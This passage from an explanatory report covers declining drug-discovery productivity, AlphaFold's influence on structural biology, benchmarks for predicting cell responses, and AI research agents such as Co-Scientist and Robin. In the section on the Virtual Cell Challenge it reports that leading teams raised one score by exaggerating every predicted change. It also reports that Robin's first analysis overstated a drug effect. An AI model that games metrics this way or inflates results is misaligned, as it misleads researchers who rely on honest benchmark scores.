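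Most scientists would regard a difference of 0.1 in predictive validity as noise. They might need hundreds of compounds with known results in patients even to tell a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 with confidence. But a tenfold rise in the number of compounds tested is easy to see, and managers can set targets for it. A company that moved from testing on infected animals to testing on isolated proteins could therefore lose 0.1 or more of predictive validity, and with it most of the benefit of its new robots, without noticing. This is the mechanism behind the "brute-force" bias that Scannell's team listed among the causes of Eroom's law.

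Companies can't easily make up for poor tests by using more of them. In one of Scannell and Bosley's simulations, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened. Three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70, and more of the candidates they select are bad. An extra test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly predicts results in patients. Researchers who check a new laboratory model only against an old one may repeat the old model's errors.

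### What happened to the good models

For this to explain sixty years of decline, the laboratory models in use must have become less predictive on average. Scannell and Bosley suggest that this happened because companies stop using good models once those models have led to effective drugs. Good models of stomach acid, for example, led to ulcer drugs that became cheap generics, which left companies little reason to keep using the models. Poor models produce no such drugs, so researchers go on using them for decades. On this account, the fruit that runs out in the orchard analogy is diseases that have both a good laboratory model and a need for new drugs.

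Cancer research fits this account. From 1955 the US National Cancer Institute screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells, and in 1985 it switched to 60 lines of human cancer cells. Such cells grow fast, and the drugs found with them worked best in fast-growing cancers such as childhood leukaemia. The same drugs did much less for most patients with slow-growing tumours. Some blood cancers double in mass within four days, while some colon cancers take ten weeks or more. The cells were good models of a small part of the disease, which Scannell and colleagues call the models' "domain of validity".

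Antibiotics allow a more direct comparison between old and new methods. Around 1930, the German scientist Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes on infected mice. One protected the mice but did nothing to bacteria in a dish, because the body had to convert it into its active form. This work led to Prontosil, the first sulfa drug. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, the drug company GSK ran 67 high-throughput screens against bacterial proteins, with up to 500,000 compounds each, and found nothing worth testing in people. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 such screens without finding a credible candidate.

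Many compounds that act on an isolated protein cannot get into a living bacterium, or the bacterium pumps them out. Domagk's tests in mice would have exposed that problem immediately. Under the simplified example's assumptions, the best of 200 compounds, chosen by a test whose results have a correlation of 0.8 with clinical value, has about twice the expected clinical value of the best of ten million chosen by a test with a correlation of 0.2.

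The comparison is a little unfair to GSK. People remember Domagk because he succeeded, and they overlook the small screens of the 1930s that failed. GSK was also looking for drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, which are harder to find, and its compound collection was better suited to other diseases. But companies found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s with tools much like Domagk's, so the change of method probably explains much of GSK's failure.

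It is less certain whether predictive validity fell across medicine as a whole. Nobody has measured it over time, and doing so would be very hard because the candidates that a test rejects never reach patients. The theory shows that a modest fall could cancel enormous gains in speed, but not that such a fall happened. Scannell has also consulted for companies that sell laboratory models, so an independent test of the idea would be useful.

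For hepatitis C, by contrast, a better model came first and drugs followed. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could hardly grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. About ten years later, researchers built "replicons", shortened versions of the virus's genetic material that copy themselves inside cells. Replicons leave out much of the real virus but keep the machinery that the drugs needed to block. High-throughput screening was useful here because replicons gave companies a good test to run on large numbers of compounds, and the resulting drugs cure most patients.

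### Putting a price on better decisions

Companies often aren't eager to pay for better tests, despite the value of those tests. One reason is that the usual way of valuing a drug doesn't account for how good a test is. An analyst multiplies the profit expected after approval by the chance of passing each stage, then subtracts the expected costs. The calculation uses the share of drugs that pass, regardless of whether they should have passed.

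Mellnik and Scannell (2025), in *Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools*, propose a method that separates right decisions from wrong ones. In its simplest form, which Scannell explained to Lubroth,

share of drugs that pass = share that are good × TPR + share that are bad × FPR

Imagine two companies that each put 100 drugs through a Phase 2 trial. At each company, 20 of the drugs work and 30 pass. Of the 30 that pass, 8 work at the company with poor trials and 16 work at the company with better trials. The standard method gives both companies the same 30% chance of passing, even though the second takes twice as many working drugs into Phase 3.

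The full version is "tripartite" because it includes the result a trial reports, the result it would report with unlimited patients, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. Recruiting more patients brings the first closer to the second, but it does not fix a trial that measures the wrong thing, such as a blood marker that has little to do with how patients feel or how long they live.

Mellnik and Scannell work through a four-stage example, choosing numbers that roughly match the industry's usual pass rates. They assume the predictive validities rather than measuring them.

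| Stage passed | Assumed predictive validity | Candidates remaining | Chance that a remaining candidate earns a good return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 5% |
| Preclinical | 0.50 | 69% | 6% |
| Phase 1 | 0.60 | 37% | 11% |
| Phase 2 | 0.65 | 12% | 24% |
| Phase 3 and approval | 0.80 | 8% | 38% |

If every test had a predictive validity of zero, the last column would be 5% in every row. Companies would still spend heavily to reject most candidates, but the ones they kept would be no better than the ones they rejected.

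Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the predictive validity of all work before human trials by 0.1 is worth nearly as much to a typical large company as doubling its profit on each drug. This estimate depends on the same untested assumptions about how scores relate to results in patients, so the conclusion that higher validity is valuable is more reliable than the amount.

### Why better models attract little money

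A company can patent a new molecule and keep competitors from selling it for years, but it is much harder to profit from a better laboratory model. Once a company publishes early results in patients, its competitors learn which target works and can make their own drugs against it without having paid for the model. Cancer researchers told Scannell this was one reason they had not replaced models they knew to be poor. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir made so much money that its price became a political controversy, but the replicons, the laboratory models that made it possible, are much less widely known.

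Academics have different reasons to avoid this work. Checking whether one mouse model resembles a human disease can take weeks of tedious effort, and leading journals rarely publish the result. Scannell told Lubroth that, put most cynically, an exciting result that turns out to be wrong does far more for an academic's career than correctly showing that something doesn't work. Company scientists often know that their models are weak, but they worry that if they admit it, managers will cut their projects.

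Information about the quality of models also gets lost before it reaches decision-makers. Scannell and colleagues cite a review of 28 documents that companies prepared for doctors running early human trials. Fewer than a third gave any reason for the choice of animal model, and none compared it with alternatives.

Companies could share the cost of better laboratory models, since they would all benefit, and some already do this for safety tests. Public funders could also pay. But universities are poorly set up to maintain and calibrate these models for decades, so public money might need to go to a different kind of institution.

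### New tools that did raise success rates

Cheap sequencing has, however, given researchers more evidence from human genetics, which is one of the best guides to choosing a drug target. Some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active. If they get less heart disease than others, a drug that blocks the protein may protect other people too. Such variants are in effect small natural experiments in humans, so researchers depend less on mice.

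*Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched 29,476 pairings of a drug target and a disease with genetic evidence about the same genes. Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase 1 to the market as those without it, and 3.7 times as likely for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. The advantage was generally largest in Phases 2 and 3, which test whether a drug works.

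The result has held up fairly well. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced it with the original data and found a ratio of 2.9 with a carefully curated public source of trial data. When they pooled several broad trial databases, the ratio fell to about 1.5, partly because a larger share of all pairings in the pooled data counted as successes, which limits how high the ratio can be. "Two to three times" is a fair summary of the curated data, but the exact figure depends on which trial data are used.

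A more serious doubt is whether genetic evidence helps companies choose successful drugs, since geneticists may study a gene more closely because a drug against it already works. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* (2017) notes that success was still 1.8 times as likely when the only support came from studies that scan the whole genome without favouring any gene, which makes this explanation less likely. However, most of the successful programmes did not begin because of genetic evidence, so *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* (2023) cautions that the benefit of deliberately following it is less certain. The best available answer is from *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019), which found that evidence from single-gene diseases did predict later successes, though this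 is only the strongest kind of genetic evidence.

Genetic evidence could be this useful and still barely affect the industry's overall productivity, because few programmes have it. Minikel and colleagues find that it supports only 4.8% of the pairings of drug target and disease now in human trials. If those are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the rest, the average success rate is about 8% higher than it would be with no genetically supported programmes. If half of all programmes had equally good support, the average would be 80% higher.

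The benefits of sequencing have also been slow to arrive. When a genetic discovery prompted a drug programme, the first human trial came 13 years later on average, and approval 21 years later. Most genetic evidence is much newer than that, so it is too early to call sequencing a failure. Conclusions about high-throughput screening of isolated proteins are firmer.

Type 2 diabetes gives some idea of whether genetic discovery itself has diminishing returns. Recent studies raised the number of genes linked to the disease from 217 to 862. Of the original 217, one (about 0.5%) was the target of a marketed drug with no stronger genetic evidence behind it. Of the 645 new genes, two (about 0.3%) were. These numbers are far too small to show a trend, but they don't suggest that the useful genes have run out. Few of these genetic links have led to a drug, whereas 4 of the 19 genes known to cause diabetes-related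 disease by themselves were targets of marketed drugs.

Biologics, such as antibodies, are drugs made in living cells, and they are another success. The Century of Biology reports that they succeed about twice as often as small molecules made by chemists. Antibodies can be extremely precise, which plausibly avoids some side effects. But companies choose which kind of drug to use for which disease, and most antibodies can only reach targets outside cells, so part of the difference may come from the targets rather than the technology. Even so, some new tools have raised the odds of success by helping researchers learn more about what works in people or make better molecules, not just by letting them test more.

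### What AI would have to improve

Companies using AI could easily repeat the mistakes of high-throughput screening. Drug Target Review's *The predictive validity crisis* reports that some early AI companies chose laboratory models because they suited machine learning, even though they represented human disease poorly. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI with data from such models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". The problem is the same whether a company tests compounds with robots or on a computer. If an AI system lets it consider a billion molecules instead of a million, but the scores predict only how tightly a molecule binds to a protein irrelevant to the disease, the extra molecules are of very little use.

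In an essay for the OECD, Scannell expected AI's near-term effect to be modest, because AI had progressed most in chemistry, where companies needed help least, and because data on poorly treated diseases were too unreliable to learn from. AI systems have since become far more capable, which weakens forecasts based on their earlier abilities. His point about data is less affected, because even an excellent system will draw wrong conclusions from experiments that misrepresent the disease.

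AI could also raise predictive validity directly, for example by combining many weak sources of evidence. Suppose four tests each have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, and their errors are unrelated. Averaging their scores gives a correlation of about 0.66 (this report's calculation), a gain that no realistic amount of extra screening could match. If all four tests make the same errors, averaging them gains nothing. An AI system that could weigh genetics, tissue samples, animal results and old trials together might get closer to the full gain than a committee of specialists does, provided that the sources make different errors.

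AI could also help researchers identify the responsible gene when a genetic study points only to a stretch of DNA. Minikel and colleagues found that genetic support predicts success better when the responsible gene is clearer, so identifying these genes should make existing data more useful without new experiments.

Another approach is to start with better data. Noetik, for example, trains AI on samples of human tumours. The company appeals to Scannell, who is sceptical of most claims about AI in drug research, though he stresses that he is judging from the outside. The Century of Biology, which is optimistic, also finds it appealing. Both favour starting with biology close to that of patients and using AI to learn more from it.

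The most direct way to check an AI system would be to have it rank drugs whose results in patients are already known, then compare its ranking with those results. Scannell and colleagues recommend this for laboratory models, and it would be much cheaper for software. But a system trained on the published literature may reproduce reported results rather than predict them, so a fair test needs trials that finished after its training. The test also needs a disease in which some drugs have worked and others have failed, but the diseases that most need better models often have almost no successful drugs.

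## Predicting protein structures and predicting how cells respond

A fair test of an AI system uses answers that it could not have seen during training. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have held such a test every two years since 1994, and in 2020 an AI system's predictions were almost as accurate as laboratory measurements. In 2025, researchers who predict how cells respond to a change in one gene began a similar contest, and so far its best entries add little to what earlier experiments showed. AI developers have worked hard on both problems, so the contrast helps show what AI needs to succeed in biology.

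### What AlphaFold predicts and what it learned from

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Scientists can easily read the order of the amino acids from DNA, but finding the shape is much harder. They usually crystallise the protein and fire X-rays at it, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that scientists have solved about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, less than 0.1% of the proteins with known sequences.

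AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned partly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1972. Since the 1990s, scientists have had to deposit their structures there to publish them. AlphaFold 2 also compares related sequences from many species. Two amino acids that are far apart along the chain may touch once it folds. A mutation in one can then spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two tend to change together as species evolve. These patterns show which parts of the chain are neighbours in the folded protein, and cheap DNA sequencing had already supplied hundreds of millions of sequences to search for them.

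In the blind contest, known as CASP, teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures scientists have solved but not yet released. Assessors score each prediction from 0 to 100, roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close enough to their measured positions. They treat 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. The winning team's average rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. The first version of AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached nearly 90 two years later.

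Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, and a year later it released more than 200 million. Each structure comes with a confidence score that tracks its real accuracy well, though not perfectly. Hill and Stein cite a careful comparison with about 100 measured structures, in which around 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while many proteins change shape when they bind to a drug or to another protein.

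### What changed in structural biology

Hill and Stein find that after 2021, scientists kept depositing protein structures solved in the laboratory at the same rate, or perhaps slightly faster, until at least early 2024. If predictions could replace experiments, the rate should have fallen. Most of the later deposits used data collected after AlphaFold's release, so scientists were not just finishing old projects.

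Researchers did change how they worked. They can turn the pattern of spots that X-rays produce into a structure more easily if they start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before 2021, they could do this only if someone had already solved a similar protein, but an AlphaFold prediction also works as a starting point. Researchers had used this shortcut about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a solved relative, and by early 2024 the gap had shrunk to less than ten points. They still had to produce and crystallise each protein, which may be why their total output barely changed.

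*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) seems to contradict this, finding that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than other structural biologists. Both results can be right, because most structures still come from people who don't use AlphaFold. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that papers citing AlphaFold 2 accounted for 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. If AlphaFold raised those researchers' output by 47%, it raised the field's total by only about 7%, which would be easy to miss in a noisy series.

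The true effect on users may also be smaller than 45%, since productive researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar track records, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Google DeepMind supported their study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept full control of the methods and the report. The study's other results hardly suggest a bias in AlphaFold's favor, since researchers who used it published only 2.5% more papers, and laboratories 5.1% more.

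AlphaFold seems to have had a larger effect on which proteins scientists study. The share of projects on proteins unlike any already in the archive had been falling for years, by 1.2 percentage points a year according to Sun and colleagues. The decline stopped after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins for which its predictions are high-confidence, so a coincidence is unlikely.

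AlphaFold made some of the harder protein structures easier to determine. Sun and colleagues argue that a tool moves researchers into less explored areas if it helps most where they know least. The older shortcut with X-ray data kept them closer to familiar proteins, because it worked best on proteins that resembled solved ones.

The same shift appears in research that merely uses protein structures. Hill and Stein followed about 547,000 important proteins, including nearly all human ones. Around 8% already had a measured structure, so predictions added little for those but gave new information about the rest. After 2021, research on the previously unsolved proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, and by 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40%. Because these figures are relative, part of the growth could come from researchers switching from solved to unsolved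 proteins rather than from more research overall.

For example, the biochemist Andrea Pauli and her team in Vienna knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. Further experiments confirmed this.

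### Whether AlphaFold has led to new drugs

Hill and Stein also looked for an increase in early drug research, using a public database of experiments that test whether compounds act on a given protein. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, they found no shift towards the proteins whose shapes it had revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and much of the work companies do at this stage is never published.

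One possible reason is that scientists had already worked out the shapes of the proteins that matter for medicine. Hill and Stein doubt this, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs act on only about 15% of those. They think it's more likely that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to start a drug project. Researchers must first learn what the protein does and whether it helps cause a disease, and they know very little about most of the proteins whose shapes were newly predicted. If so, the recent growth in basic research on these proteins could lead to more drug projects later.

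Ampudia Vicente and Richardson are more positive about applied research. Clinical articles were twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold 2 as an ordinary structural biology paper. But when they compared researchers instead of papers, AlphaFold users gained no extra clinical citations, so the difference may mainly reflect which papers mention AlphaFold. Fortune (2025), citing Google DeepMind's data, reports that more than 400 successful patent applications mention AlphaFold. Citations and patents suggest interest but don't show that any patient has benefited.

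The bioinformatician Tommy Tang writes in Chatomics' *AI in pharma* (2026) that he still can't name a clinical success that happened because of AlphaFold. This is unsurprising, since a drug project that began in 2021 would normally still be years from approval. Even future successes may be hard to attribute to AlphaFold, because researchers now use it routinely alongside many other tools. Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, says that more than three million scientists have used the AlphaFold database.

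### Predicting how a cell responds

Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, but a liver cell and a neuron use them very differently. Scientists measure how active each gene is by counting the RNA copies a cell makes from it. To learn what a gene does, they can turn it down with a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR and see which other genes become more or less active. They can do this for hundreds of genes in one experiment, turning down each gene in a different group of cells.

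Perturbation prediction means forecasting these results without doing the experiment. A model that could do this for any gene or drug in any type of cell would be a "virtual cell". The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, hopes scientists will be able to use one to screen thousands of treatments on a computer and pick those that push diseased cells towards a healthy state. Several groups have built "foundation models" for this purpose. They train a large model on the gene activity of millions of cells, then adapt it to particular tasks, much as developers do with language models.

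Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. They began with an experiment in which scientists had turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. As a comparison, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues simply added the separate effects together:

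activity after changing A and B = activity after A + activity after B − activity in unaltered cells

Activity is on a logarithmic scale here. If a gene's activity is 5 in unaltered cells, 6 after changing A and 4.5 after changing B, the formula gives 5.5 after changing both. Every deep learning model made substantially larger errors than the formula over the 1,000 most active genes.

Biologists would most like a model to find pairs of genes that have unexpected effects in combination. Adding the genes' separate effects together cannot, by definition, reveal these pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues counted about 5,000 such unexpected effects among 124,000 possibilities, and none of the models found them better than a rule that always predicts no change. Several models also made nearly the same prediction whichever genes the experimenters had altered.

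Predicting the effect of altering a gene is harder when that gene was never altered in the training data. On this task, deep learning models were compared with a simple linear model and with the average response to altering all the other genes. Across three datasets, no deep learning model consistently beat either of them. Another linear model consistently performed best. It had first been trained on separate experiments that altered genes one at a time, and in two of the three tests those experiments used a different cell line.

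Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code, so they are less likely to have run the models badly. They used only four datasets from two cell lines, but other groups have reached similar results. In *Systema*, a comparison across ten datasets, simple averages did about as well as established methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also beat the leading models with a simple method in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. All three work at Pfizer, which would gain from a model that worked.

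### The argument over scoring

Defenders of the models reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. Turning down one gene usually leaves most others almost unchanged, so a forecast close to the average has a small total error even if it misses the few changes that a biologist cares about. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, but considers the question unsettled. It recommends choosing the measure according to what the model is for, which seems sensible, though it also lets developers pick a measure that suits their model.

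The Arc Institute ran into this problem when it launched its annual Virtual Cell Challenge, modelled on CASP. For the 2025 contest, it reduced the activity of 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, gave the teams some of the results and asked them to predict the rest. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* (2025), almost every model did worse than a naive baseline on one of the three measures, the average error across all genes. Since the rules did not penalise this, the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures. Some also found they could raise one of those scores by exaggerating the size of every predicted change.

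The models had improved at distinguishing the effects of different genes and at identifying which genes would respond, but Arc concluded that they did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines. The winning team, from BioMap Research, had found the same with purely AI-based approaches and added ordinary statistics to its model, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data.

For 2026, Arc made the task harder and more useful. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that many important cells are rare or won't grow outside the body, so scientists can't easily experiment on them. The teams therefore had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only unaltered cells, though they could learn from any other data. Arc scored them on six measures instead of three.

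The gene-sequencing company Illumina won with 0.440 points, well ahead of a two-person team called FlowState with 0.335. The teams in second to seventh place finished within 0.02 points of each other. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a report in a Chinese technology outlet, describes how the leading teams looked up what had happened when scientists turned down the same gene in other cells, then adjusted the result for the new cells. Earlier experiments in just two widely used cell lines covered 298 of the 300 genes.

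Arc's analysis of the ten best models in the practice round found that they captured what cells have in common but missed much of what makes each type different. When scientists turn down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the models predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. They also predicted too many changes. A typical knockdown significantly altered 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said current models add little to a direct measurement from another cell line.

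### Whether more data and bigger models help

AI developers have steadily improved language models by making them larger and training them on more text. The evidence that size helps is weaker for models of cells. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared four-layer and 33-layer versions of one foundation model and found no difference in performance. Training on millions of unaltered cells gave only a small benefit over starting from random numbers. In the 2026 challenge, Xaira, a drug company with a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, finished just behind FlowState, which used no such model.

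Data from experiments that alter genes seem to be much more useful. They produced the best results in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests, and Illumina (2026) credits its win to an atlas of such experiments covering more than 200 cell lines. Illumina sells sequencing machines, so it has an interest in this explanation. It also used a careful statistical method to weight each earlier experiment, so its lead can't be due to data alone. FlowState, a team of two, came second with public data after cleaning and aligning 222 datasets from 128 studies. That work may have helped as much as a large private collection would have.

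Protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, also helped several leading teams in 2025. The teams used them to describe the protein that each altered gene makes, so that a model could use what it had learned about similar proteins. This suggests that combining different kinds of biological data can help, though it doesn't show that larger protein models would help more.

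AlphaFold's history suggests that the amount of data doesn't explain everything. The Protein Data Bank grows by about 10% a year, so AlphaFold 2 had perhaps a fifth more structures to learn from than its predecessor two years earlier. Yet its score rose from nearly 60 to nearly 90, and Kohli says the team had radically redesigned the system in between. A better design can evidently get far more out of similar data, but no one knows whether such a design exists for cells.

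Daphne Koller, a machine learning researcher who founded the drug company insitro, believes the main problem is a shortage of data. DeepTech深科技's *机器学习先驱Daphne Koller警告* (2026) reports on her August 2026 essay, "Drug Discovery Has No Magic Wands". In her metaphor, the industry has become good at making keys (molecules) but keeps making them for the wrong locks (targets that don't drive the disease). The number of active drug programmes rose from about 11,000 in the mid-2010s to 21,000 in 2024, while the number of new targets entering development each year fell from about 100 to 30.

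Koller argues that an AI could not find better targets just by reading the whole scientific literature, because the literature covers only experiments that people have already done. The largest cell atlases contain hundreds of millions of cells, but nearly all of the data shows cells as they are, not how they respond to a change. A gene may be unusually active in sick people because it causes the disease or because the disease affects it, and only an experiment can reliably show which. Koller estimates that a fuller causal map would need about 1,000 times as much data.

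That number is plausible. Humans have about 20,000 genes, which make about 200 million pairs. Testing every pair in a single type of cell, with 100 cells for each pair, would take 20 billion cells. A thousandfold increase on today's atlases would mean hundreds of billions of cells. The Arc Institute, which also calls data the biggest barrier, plans experiments on just over one billion.

But a good model doesn't need data on every case. AlphaFold learned from structures for less than 0.1% of known proteins and predicted the rest without new experiments, so it closed a similar gap of about a thousandfold. Koller's estimate is better read as what it would take to map cells largely by measurement. A model that generalised well, or that chose its experiments cleverly, could reduce the number of measurements needed. Her company has spent eight years and a great deal of money collecting such measurements,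 and has yet to test a drug from its own platform in people.

### Is complexity the obstacle?

Protein folding was, in one sense, as complex as any problem in science. A small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ different shapes, far too many to check one by one. Kohli lists such a vast space of possibilities as one of the features that made the problem suitable for AI, along with a clear, measurable goal and decades of data. People often say that AI struggles with biology because living things are so complex, but the number of possibilities can't be what separates predicting protein structures from predicting how cells respond.

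| | Protein structure | Response of a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A shape that scientists can measure to near-atomic accuracy | An average over many varied cells, which also depends on the laboratory's methods |
| Data | About 130,000 structures and hundreds of millions of sequences | Hundreds of millions of cells, most of them unaltered |
| Effect of context | Usually one main shape | Different responses in different types of cell |
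| Cost of checking | Often $100,000 and months for one structure | One experiment covers hundreds of genes, but only in cells that grow in a laboratory |

Context probably explains the most. AlphaFold is weakest when a protein's shape depends on its surroundings, such as when it binds to a drug, and the virtual cell models also fail mainly at predicting responses particular to each cell type. Finding the same weakness in two such different systems is stronger evidence than finding it in one. Complexity, in the narrower sense of how many genes a knockdown alters, may also matter. The 2026 models did worst on a brain tumour cell line in which a typical knockdown altered 102 genes, three or four times as many as in the other two test lines.

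Predicting how cells respond is also difficult because there is no stable right answer. Counting a cell's RNA destroys the cell, so scientists can't compare the same cell before and after a change and have to compare groups of cells instead. Laboratories also use different methods and even different names for genes. Tang says a colleague found that up to a quarter of the samples in a large public archive of gene activity were mislabeled. A model trained on such data also learns its errors.

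Researchers have more data on cells by simple count, but more useful data on proteins. Mutations have altered proteins for billions of years, and natural selection has mostly kept the versions that still fold and work. Each protein sequence is thus the result of a sort of experiment that scientists did not have to run. Evolution has left no comparable record of how a human liver cell responds to losing a gene, so researchers have to run those experiments themselves.

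AI succeeded at predicting protein structures even though verifying a structure costs far more than verifying the effect of one gene in a dish. It helped that structural biologists had already spent decades determining structures by experiment.

An accurate virtual cell may still be possible. The best CASP scores stayed low for more than twenty years before rising by about 50 points in four years, so extending the trend from 2016 would have given a badly wrong forecast for 2020. The Virtual Cell Challenge has run only twice. But an AlphaFold prediction describes a molecule that works in much the same way in a patient as in a test tube, whereas even a perfect virtual cell would only predict the result of an experiment on cells. Its value to medicine would still be limited by how well that experiment predicts what happens in patients.

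## AI research agents and automated laboratories

An AI model that can't yet predict how a cell will respond can still suggest an experiment and learn from the result. AI research agents do this by reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and analysing data over many steps, while people or robots do the physical work. In an automated laboratory, robots run the experiments, and an AI system may choose each batch using the results of the last one.

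Three systems have produced the best-known results. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had directed about 36,000 experiments at Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs automated biology laboratories. In May, *Nature* published papers on Google's Co-Scientist and on Robin, a system from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. All three succeeded in laboratory tests, but on quite different kinds of problem.

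### Finding new uses for old drugs

Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents, some of which propose hypotheses while others criticise, rank and improve them. Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, used it to look for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring that can lead to cirrhosis. Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how he asked the system for three candidates and picked two more himself that featured prominently in research on the disease. He then tested all five on live human liver cells.

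Neither of Peltz's own picks helped, but two of Co-Scientist's three picks blocked fibrosis and promoted liver cell regeneration. The best, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring.

Five drugs are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five were going to work and the AI chose its three at random, it would pick both 30% of the time. Peltz's picks were also a fairly weak comparison, because a drug already studied heavily for fibrosis would probably be in use by now if it worked well. The result is better evidence that the AI can find good candidates in neglected parts of the literature, since only a handful of papers had connected one of its picks with liver fibrosis.

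It is also uncertain how well the test predicts a drug's effect in patients. Peltz's team used organoids, tiny pieces of lab-grown tissue containing several types of liver cell. *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* attributes the shortage of treatments to poor animal and laboratory models, the same problem Scannell describes across medicine. Organoids may be better models, but this won't be known until some of these drugs have been tried in patients.

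Robin also looks for new uses for old drugs, but it analyses the experimental data as well. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The system reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten biological mechanisms behind the disease, each with a way to test drugs against it. Its top-ranked plan was to help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away worn-out material. After reading about 400 papers on this process and on existing treatments, it proposed and ranked 30 drugs.

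The researchers tested the top five on human eye cells, adding beads that glow once a cell swallows them. Robin's analysis showed that a laboratory compound called Y-27632 made the cells swallow more beads. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, another eye disease.

The size of the improvement depended on who analysed the data. In the 2025 preprint, Robin calculated that ripasudil increased the cells' activity 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analyst found an increase of only 1.75-fold. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Robin's figure had fallen to 1.89-fold by the time of the *Nature* paper. An analyst has to distinguish the signals of single living cells from those of clumps or debris, and those choices can change the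 result. Robin can repeat an analysis ten times and look for a consensus, but Ghareeb and colleagues say it still relies heavily on instructions that experts write for each kind of data.

*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". This slightly overstates the AI's role, because people chose the disease, wrote the instructions for the analysis and changed the experiment to use beads, which were easier to get than the natural eye material Robin suggested.

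The discovery also built closely on published work. The papers Robin reviewed included one showing that Y-27632 had this effect on human eye cells, and ripasudil blocks the same enzyme. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse's researchers acknowledge it was not a "move 37", a reference to a famously surprising move by a Go-playing AI.

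But a connection can be obvious in hindsight and still go unnoticed for years. Scientists knew by 2010 how the cancer drug dabrafenib acts on cells, but took another ten years to discover that it might prevent hearing loss. If agents can find such connections sooner, patients could benefit even if no single idea is brilliant. A drug that people already take also has a safety record. However, nobody has yet tested in patients whether ripasudil slows the loss of sight. Robin's team also compared its drugs only with untreated cells, so the experiment doesn't show whether Robin chose them any better than an eye specialist would have.

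### Optimising a recipe

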